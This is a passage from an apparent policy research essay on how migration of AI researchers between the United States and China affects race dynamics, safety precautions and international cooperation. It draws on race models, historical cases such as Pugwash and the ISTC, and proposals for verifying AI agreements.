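| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
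|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity between teams raises the risk. Adding teams also raises it, but can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ) and each team knows only its own strength, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a strong reason to cut corners.

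### What migration does to the gap

The analysis below applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to migration, which they did not discuss. It counts skilled people, money and other resources as parts of a team's capability, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) does in its account of the model.

When a researcher moves from the trailing state to the leader, the capability gap widens both because the trailing state loses her work and because the leader gains it. For example, if the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival has 0.6, the move of a group of researchers worth 0.1 widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.4.

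| Case | Leader | Rival | Gap | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 75% |
| The group moves from the rival to the leader | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| The group leaves the rival for a country outside the race | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| The group returns from the leader to the rival | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the wider lead lets the leader take twice as many precautions. In the last row, the same number of people move in the opposite direction, which leaves the leader no room for precautions.

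The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured capability or enmity on these scales. The group is also implausibly large, since it accounts for a sixth of the rival's capability. A researcher may not contribute equally to both states. If a shortage of chips already limits the rival, it may lose almost nothing when she leaves. A leading state with thousands of similar researchers may gain little.

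### Whether a lead makes states careful

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck plays a part, so the more capable state does not always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves a state's odds. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, so both states are careful however large the gap in capability. Migration would therefore matter most for safety when decisiveness is high.

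The evidence that people behave as the model predicts is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps but risked their winnings. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less. But this finding was exploratory and came after the experiment's planned tests had found nothing. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis, and it seemed to disappear among people who had just made an unsafe choice. Winners had also taken more risks on average than losers, so the participants who got ahead had often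 been less careful.

In the experiment, each player risked only their own winnings, but a reckless loser in an AI race between states could harm everybody. Armstrong's model leaves out this danger because only the winner builds the AI. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows a trailing state to use a technology before anyone has learned how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. But a capable and very hostile trailing state will gamble on the unsafe technology, and the shared risk can then fall if it catches up. Drawing researchers away from such a state would be dangerous if it remained strong enough to gamble, and would become safer only once it was too weak to try.

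Two equally capable rivals might also restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Both face a disaster if the more advanced firm goes past the safe level. When the danger is high enough, two tied firms will both pause unless they are already too far past that level. A firm in the lead will stop at some distance past the safe level and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up.

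In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams that are tied abandon all caution. The difference arises because his teams choose once, without seeing what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that teams in such a model cannot coordinate over time. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, states can be cautious even without a wide lead between them, and returning researchers who close the gap would not necessarily cause a disaster.

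### A faster leader

Armstrong's model does not include dates, but safety research takes time. Suppose the leading state could reach a dangerous level of capability in 30 months and its rival in 36. If emigration makes the leader 10% faster and the rival 10% slower, the leader could get there in 27 months and the rival in 40.

If the leading state uses its wider lead to wait as long as it can without being overtaken, dangerous AI arrives in month 40 instead of month 36, which allows four more months of safety research. If it works at full speed, dangerous AI arrives almost three months earlier than it would have without the migration.

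The four extra months come entirely from the rival's loss of talent. If the emigrants had gone to a country outside the race, the leader could still have waited until month 40, and its earliest possible date would have stayed at month 30. For someone who cares only about time for safety research, a researcher who leaves Beijing for a university in a country with no frontier laboratory is therefore at least as useful as one who joins OpenAI. A researcher who works on safety after she arrives is an exception, because she improves precautions without making the leader faster.

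Migration may also raise the total amount of research. *The global race for talent* (Prato, 2025) studied inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Galt's Gulch for Talent* (2025), they patented 33% more a year after moving, and the co-inventors they left behind patented 16% more. If AI researchers respond in the same way, emigration speeds up AI research in both the countries they leave and the countries they move to.

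The 16% gain contrasts with the German evidence from the 1930s, when scientists who lost a co-author became less productive. This is probably because Prato's emigrants kept working with their old colleagues, though less often, while dismissal and exile usually ended such partnerships. Research ties between China and the United States fall somewhere between these cases. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that the two countries have been moving apart since the 2000s, both in whom their researchers work with and in whose ideas they use. Colleagues who stay in China therefore probably gain less from emigration than those who stay in Europe.

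In Prato's model, a tax cut that ended Europe's brain drain would raise European productivity growth by 3% for the first 25 years but lower it by 3% in the long run, because Europe would miss out on ideas from America. A race to build powerful AI could end long before 25 years have passed, and in that time losing talent would mostly hurt the trailing state.

#### Competition inside the leading state

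The leader in Armstrong's model is a single team, but several companies compete at the frontier in the United States. The gap between the best team and the second best determines safety, and both teams may be in California. If immigrants spread evenly across American laboratories, the country's lead over China grows, but no company gains any room to be more cautious.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories in one country with no foreign rival. They race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes them 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so the important result is the size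 of the difference. Most of the difference comes from competition for commercial leadership, which would continue however far China fell behind.

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

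Recent experience suggests that a lead does not by itself make AI developers more cautious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, at a time when American companies were ahead of Chinese ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. He thought companies could slow down together without giving up America's lead, though some forms of coordination would need government help. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) took the opposite view. Leaders who agree with Leavy would try to extend any lead that immigration gave them.

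### What researchers carry with them

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed competitors. American trade-secret law does little to stop this because, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes, it protects particular secrets but not an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience. The paper concludes that important insights rarely stay within one institution or country.

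Emigrants and returnees both carry tacit knowledge. An engineer from DeepSeek could show an American laboratory how to train a good model on few chips, and a returnee from Google could show a Chinese laboratory how to organise a very large training run. The returnee's knowledge probably narrows the gap more than the emigrant's widens it, because the trailing side has more to learn. In the example with dates, the leader would lose half of its four-month gain if returnees' knowledge saved the rival two months of failed experiments.

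Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Chinese models such as Kimi. Yang Zhilin founded the company that makes Kimi after completing his doctorate in Pittsburgh, so some of what he learned there has returned to the United States as software.

The race might slow if knowledge spread instantly. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding at once slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Real job moves spread knowledge slowly and incompletely, so rivals stay close together but can still win, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model.

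Emigrants also bring news of how far their home country has got, which can ease a race or intensify it. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted that it was. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A few well-placed emigrants might have corrected the mistake. But news of a rival's success can intensify a race. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 surprised American policymakers. President Eisenhower gave the delayed American programme priority again, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

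An emigrant's information also goes out of date. Albert Einstein, who had left Germany, later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better information about a rival's progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Frequent movement of staff between laboratories would shorten the time that progress stays hidden. Armstrong's conclusion differs because the teams in that model use the information only to decide how much risk they need to take to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's players can respond to it by slowing down.

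### How the trailing state may respond

A state that loses researchers will try to keep the gap from widening, most directly through exit controls. If the controls work, the trailing state keeps its researchers and the leading state does not gain them. But the controls also discourage researchers abroad from returning with the knowledge that a trailing state needs most.

Espionage can replace some of the knowledge that emigrating engineers take with them. A stolen file contains code and designs but little of the judgement needed to use them, so it is more useful to a state that still has good engineers. Theft also reveals how far ahead the leader is. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, knowing the gap makes the race more dangerous if the two sides turn out to be close and less dangerous if they are far apart.

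The trailing state can also spend more on chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from tighter controls, but DeepSeek's founder has also called computing power his main shortage. But if chips can't easily replace researchers, buying more chips increases the capability lost when a researcher later leaves.

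Open-weight models are a cheaper way to keep up. Russia's reliance on Qwen shows that a state can use much of the leaders' work without employing the people who did it, but a country that waits for others to release their models will always be behind them. China, by contrast, releases open models itself. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that this can make a country under restrictions more resilient and attract outside developers to its technology. Some of those developers improve Chinese models without moving to China.

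A state may also stop competing for the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons but have chosen not to risk a race. North Korea, which was less capable but more hostile, built them anyway. Russia also seems to have given up on frontier AI, though probably more because it lacks chips and money than because of emigration.

### Recruit, restrict or leave researchers alone

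Some American writers want the United States to recruit as many of China's researchers as possible. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for a "ruthlessly pragmatic" policy that would keep American talent, attract foreigners and target the AI talent of adversaries. Washington Examiner's *How the US can drain China’s brain* proposes using visas and asylum as national security tools, since many Chinese scientists would rather live in a free country. The race model supports them up to a point, because every researcher who moves widens the American lead by both strengthening the United States and weakening China, and a state with a comfortable lead can choose to be careful.

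The United States probably could not recruit enough people to make a difference. Noahpinion's *Can we actually "brain-drain" China?* flatly concludes that the country can't, although it favours skilled immigration for the benefit of America's economy and moral image. The conference counts support this conclusion, since the number of Chinese-trained researchers working in China has grown much faster than the number abroad. An open campaign to lure away China's AI staff would also give Beijing a reason to tighten its exit controls.

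One argument for restricting entry is that some researchers later return home with what they have learned. Most of the DeepSeek authors who once had an American affiliation now work in China, "carrying methods and credentials built inside the U.S. research system", as the Hoover Institution puts it. If the United States had not admitted them, China might have had to discover some of those methods for itself. Even the Quincy Institute, which opposes broad restrictions, concedes that limiting access may weaken China. Another argument is that the leading country advances more slowly with fewer immigrants, which gives everyone longer to prepare.

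If Chinese researchers keep returning home at recent rates, admitting them still widens the American lead, except for those who are almost certain to go back. A government that wants its AI companies to slow down can limit them directly instead of turning away researchers, which would leave its rival better staffed.

Others object to treating researchers as strategic assets at all. The Quincy Institute sees the contest as one between systems, not a zero-sum race for individual scientists. It recommends "smart openness", with safeguards only in clearly defined sensitive fields.

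ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic's argument that democracies should secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 to avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. It says this argument assumes, among other things, that transformative AI is about two years away and that only decisions made in that short window will count. If the contest lasts for decades, the hostility created by winning a lead by 2028 may outlast the lead itself.

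In the race model, this objection concerns enmity. The leader's safety is Δ/e, so a recruitment drive that doubles the gap leaves safety unchanged if it also doubles enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so safety is 50%. If recruitment widens the gap to 0.4 but raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 40%. In the earlier example, enmity was already 0.8 and safety only 25%, so the same recruitment would raise safety to 40% even if enmity rose to its maximum of 1.

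The harm such a campaign could do therefore depends on how hostile the two states already are. Beijing's requirement that AI staff get approval to travel suggests that it already regards them as strategic assets. But a Chinese engineer choosing between jobs in Hangzhou and California may still care whether Americans see her as a colleague or as a gain at China's expense.

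## Effects on cooperation between states

Researchers who move between rival states can help those states reach and keep agreements. They may build personal trust and a shared technical vocabulary, so that negotiators on both sides understand a proposal in the same way. Their movements may give early warning of a secret project, and those who learn of a violation may report it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain restraint more easily when each can see the other's progress, so information from staff could be useful even to governments that distrust each other.

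### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The best-studied example of trust between scientists from rival states is the Pugwash Conferences, a series of unofficial talks of the kind diplomats call Track II diplomacy. The conferences began in 1957 in Pugwash, Canada, and brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Some of the Western organisers were emigrants, including Joseph Rotblat, the long-serving secretary general, who had come to Britain from Poland.

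Supporters of Pugwash claim the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as its greatest success. The treaty limited each superpower to two sites for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists had argued that such defences were dangerous because a country facing them would build more warheads to get through. They also argued that each side would be tempted to strike first in a crisis, because its defences would cope better with a weakened retaliation than with a full attack. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examines whether this argument reached Soviet leaders through Pugwash, relying largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

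There is good evidence that the Americans persuaded at least one important Soviet scientist. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him credited those meetings with the change. Soviet scientists could have read the same argument in American journals, but the articles were about American interests, and Soviet scientists had less reason to trust the writers.

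It is less clear that the scientists changed their leaders' minds. They had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but almost no record survives of what they told him. Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials, and they wanted an arms control agreement anyway. If their advisers had already decided that missile defence would not work, they lost little by giving it up. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that leaders still had hopes for the technology and that the scientists' warnings mattered.

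A 1972 Soviet assessment, quoted in slides published by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six treaties. But Mikhail Millionshchikov, who wrote it, led the Soviet Pugwash group and was reporting on its achievements. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) says more cautiously that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly, but many relevant documents are still classified.

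Whatever influence the Pugwash conferences had in Moscow depended on Soviet scientists who went home after each meeting and could raise the American argument with Brezhnev. An emigrant could have explained the argument just as well but would not have had that access.

### Unofficial talks on AI safety

Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares Pugwash with the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University founded the dialogues in 2023. Both Chinese founders had worked for American institutions. Yao taught at Princeton before he moved to Beijing in 2004, and Zhang spent many years at Microsoft.

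The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London meeting, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that AI developers should not cross |
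| Venice, 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai, 2025 | AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

The London statement warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today. It called on governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at testing them. The signatories signed in a personal capacity, so none of these statements binds a government.

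Some participants have the access to officials that Pugwash needed. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Yao helps to lead China's AI safety institute, as do the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Yi Zeng. Official talks have also resumed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, two years after the previous official one. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold further talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

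Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua security scholar, proposes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that official talks begin with cyberattacks and biological misuse, the two subjects of the London statement. There is no public evidence that the scientists' dialogues changed either government's policy, and both governments had their own reasons to worry about these dangers. In the Chinese version of the article, from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao says that experts have already discussed many of the technical issues at IDAIS and similar meetings, so the main obstacle is now political. If so, the dialogues have helped to create a common technical language, but more of them would achieve little until the two governments trust each other more.

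### Joint papers and travel

Since 2018, Americans and Chinese have done more joint AI research than any other two nationalities, according to an alphaXiv study reported by Metz and Tan in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Microsoft, which has long run laboratories in China, shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers.

This collaboration is no longer growing as fast as the field. Feng reports in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* that American and Chinese researchers wrote about 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, down from more than 10,000 the year before. The Emerging Technology Observatory, using different data, found a 3% increase over a year, which was still slower than earlier growth. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They place the peak of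 international collaboration between 2017 and 2021 and call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

The share of papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers could fall without any hostility or avoidance, because Chinese researchers now have far more potential partners at home. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that authors based in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 level.

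Emigrants can maintain research ties by working with former colleagues, but Russia's experience suggests that war can outweigh this effect. Ding found that Russia's research links with the West weakened after 2022, while its links with neighbouring countries grew, even though many Russian scholars had moved abroad.

Nobody appears to have measured whether travel limits have reduced attendance at scientific meetings or unofficial talks. Metz and Tan report that Chinese researchers in America hesitate to leave the country because officials might not let them back in. On the Chinese side, Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) records that Yao and Zhang attended the London meeting in April 2026. But both men are senior academics, and the meeting took place a month before the first reports that staff at private AI firms needed approval to travel. A better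 test would be whether engineers from Alibaba or DeepSeek attend the next meeting abroad.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He knew the field well, having helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

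Flyorov was right, but his letter was not the only warning. Högselius and Klüppelberg note in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had reported the British and American effort since shortly after Germany's invasion in June 1941. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942. His discovery also encouraged a race instead of an agreement. Early warning helps states cooperate mainly when they already have an agreement and want to know whether the other side is keeping it.

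Missing papers would reveal less about AI, because leading companies already publish little. Staff moves may be more informative, at least in America. When Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, unveiled the company's "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. Other researchers announce their own moves. Yao Shunyu wrote in a blog post that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had called China a security threat. A program that tracked people by name could easily confuse him with another Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent.

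Outsiders might detect a secret government project if several specialists in one field left their universities at about the same time, stopped attending conferences and removed their online profiles. If Chinese officials restrict travel by the people they consider most important, foreigners who notice who has stopped travelling could also learn whom the state values, though not what those people are working on.

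Staff also drop out of public view when they join a start-up, fall ill or have a child. Suppose an analyst watches 100 institutes, one of which has started a secret project. Staff drop out of view at 80% of institutes with such a project and at 5% of those without one. The analyst can expect 0.8 true alarms and about five false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. If an independent signal of the same quality, such as unusual purchases of chips, points to the same institute, the chance that it has a secret project rises to about 72%. Staff movements are therefore a reason to look more closely at an institute, but not enough to accuse a government of cheating.

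### Interviews and whistleblowers

Proposals for verifying AI agreements usually combine checks on chips and data centres with information from staff. Inspectors could interview engineers, and whistleblower programmes could protect people who report a forbidden training run. A satellite can spot a large data centre, but an engineer there knows what it is training and whether managers have hidden anything from inspectors.

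The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much one specialist can reveal. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence about Biopreparat, a huge network of institutes that was developing biological weapons in breach of a 1972 treaty. Western governments had suspected a programme but had badly underestimated its size. If Moscow had refused him permission to travel, they might have learned how large it was much later.

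Emigrants can also mislead. An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used the story to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted lying. Inspectors therefore also need physical evidence or other witnesses.

Exit controls make interviews and whistleblowing harder. An engineer who cannot leave has to speak within reach of the government she is accusing. Even if she can travel, she may keep quiet because her family cannot. In 2002 the United Nations Security Council tried to solve this problem in Iraq by giving weapons inspectors the right to interview scientists abroad and to take their families with them, but no such interviews took place before the war.

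An AI agreement could include the same right, and a government's refusal to let a witness travel would be a warning sign. But without an explicit exemption, an engineer who described a training method to foreign inspectors might risk being barred from leaving the country under China's new exit rules.

### The International Science and Technology Center

Western governments had good reason to fear that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at a Soviet bioweapons laboratory, wrote in his memoir that in March 1992 he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

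The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which began work in Moscow in 1994. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research in areas such as vaccines, fusion power and space debris, mostly at their own institutes, and monitored the projects.

By its own account, the ISTC received about $1 billion and spent more than $868 million of it on over 2,700 projects, with grants to more than 75,000 scientists. That is less than $12,000 per scientist over two decades. The annual figures in NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* imply an average of about $2,300 in 2010. About 60,000 of the people the ISTC worked with were in Russia.

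The best evidence of the programme's effect comes from a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state such as Iran or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among the others, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Of all respondents, 61% said that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses.

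These results probably overstate the programme's benefits. The State Department's ISTC programme paid for the survey, and Russia's atomic energy ministry did not let the researchers into its institutes. Scientists who won grants may also have had better prospects than those who did not, and so less reason to consider Iran. The survey recorded what people said they might do, and nobody knows how many went. Soros's emergency grants offer a better test of whether small sums keep people in science, but Ganguli's study of them did not cover weapons work.

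In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev decreed that Russia would leave the ISTC. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told The Moscow Times (2011) that the centre had been "a lifeline in the 1990s", but by then oil revenue had allowed the Russian state to pay its scientists again. The last Russian projects ended in December 2014, the Moscow office closed in July 2015, and the secretariat moved to Kazakhstan.

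#### A similar centre for AI

Grants on this scale would be unlikely to attract engineers at Alibaba or OpenAI, who are well paid and have many other offers. A similar centre could be more useful if states agreed to limit frontier training, because many specialists would then lose their usual work and countries outside the agreement might try to hire them. Fortune's sources put the number of people who could advance research on large models at 2,000. Paying that many people $500,000 each would cost $1 billion a year, which is more than the ISTC spent on projects in its first 20 years but very little compared with what the large technology companies spend on data centres.

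The centre could pay them to work on safety, medicine or the tools that inspectors need. Joint projects would also bring foreign colleagues into regular contact with each laboratory, making sudden staffing changes easier to notice. But AI skills move easily between civilian and military work, and a government could use the centre's money to keep a team together until it was ready to break the agreement. Russia's departure shows that a host state can end such an arrangement once it no longer needs the money.

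### When the advocates of cooperation leave

Emigration can also harm cooperation by removing its domestic supporters. Many of the Russian IT workers who left opposed their government, so Russian companies and institutes have fewer people left who might argue for an agreement with the West or report that Russia had broken one.

How much the loss of emigrants' advice matters depends on whether anyone in power would have listened to it. A web developer in Kazan had no influence on the Kremlin before she left. A prominent scientist might have had some, but staying in the country does not guarantee it. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged Soviet leaders in 1967 to accept limits on missile defence. They ignored him, and in 1968 he lost his access to secret work after publishing an essay abroad. For Russia the larger loss may come later, since some of the 30-year-olds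 who left in 2022 would have been senior enough to advise the government by the 2040s.

Several of China's best-known advocates of cooperation on AI safety have lived in both China and the United States. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan all worked in America before making their careers in Beijing. Their American years may not be the reason for their views, and Yi Zeng holds similar ones after a career spent mainly in China. But people like them have both the trust of foreign colleagues and access to officials at home, a combination that permanent emigrants and people who have never left are unlikely to have. A Chinese engineer now at Google could one day play the same role if she can return to Beijing and still travel to meetings abroad.
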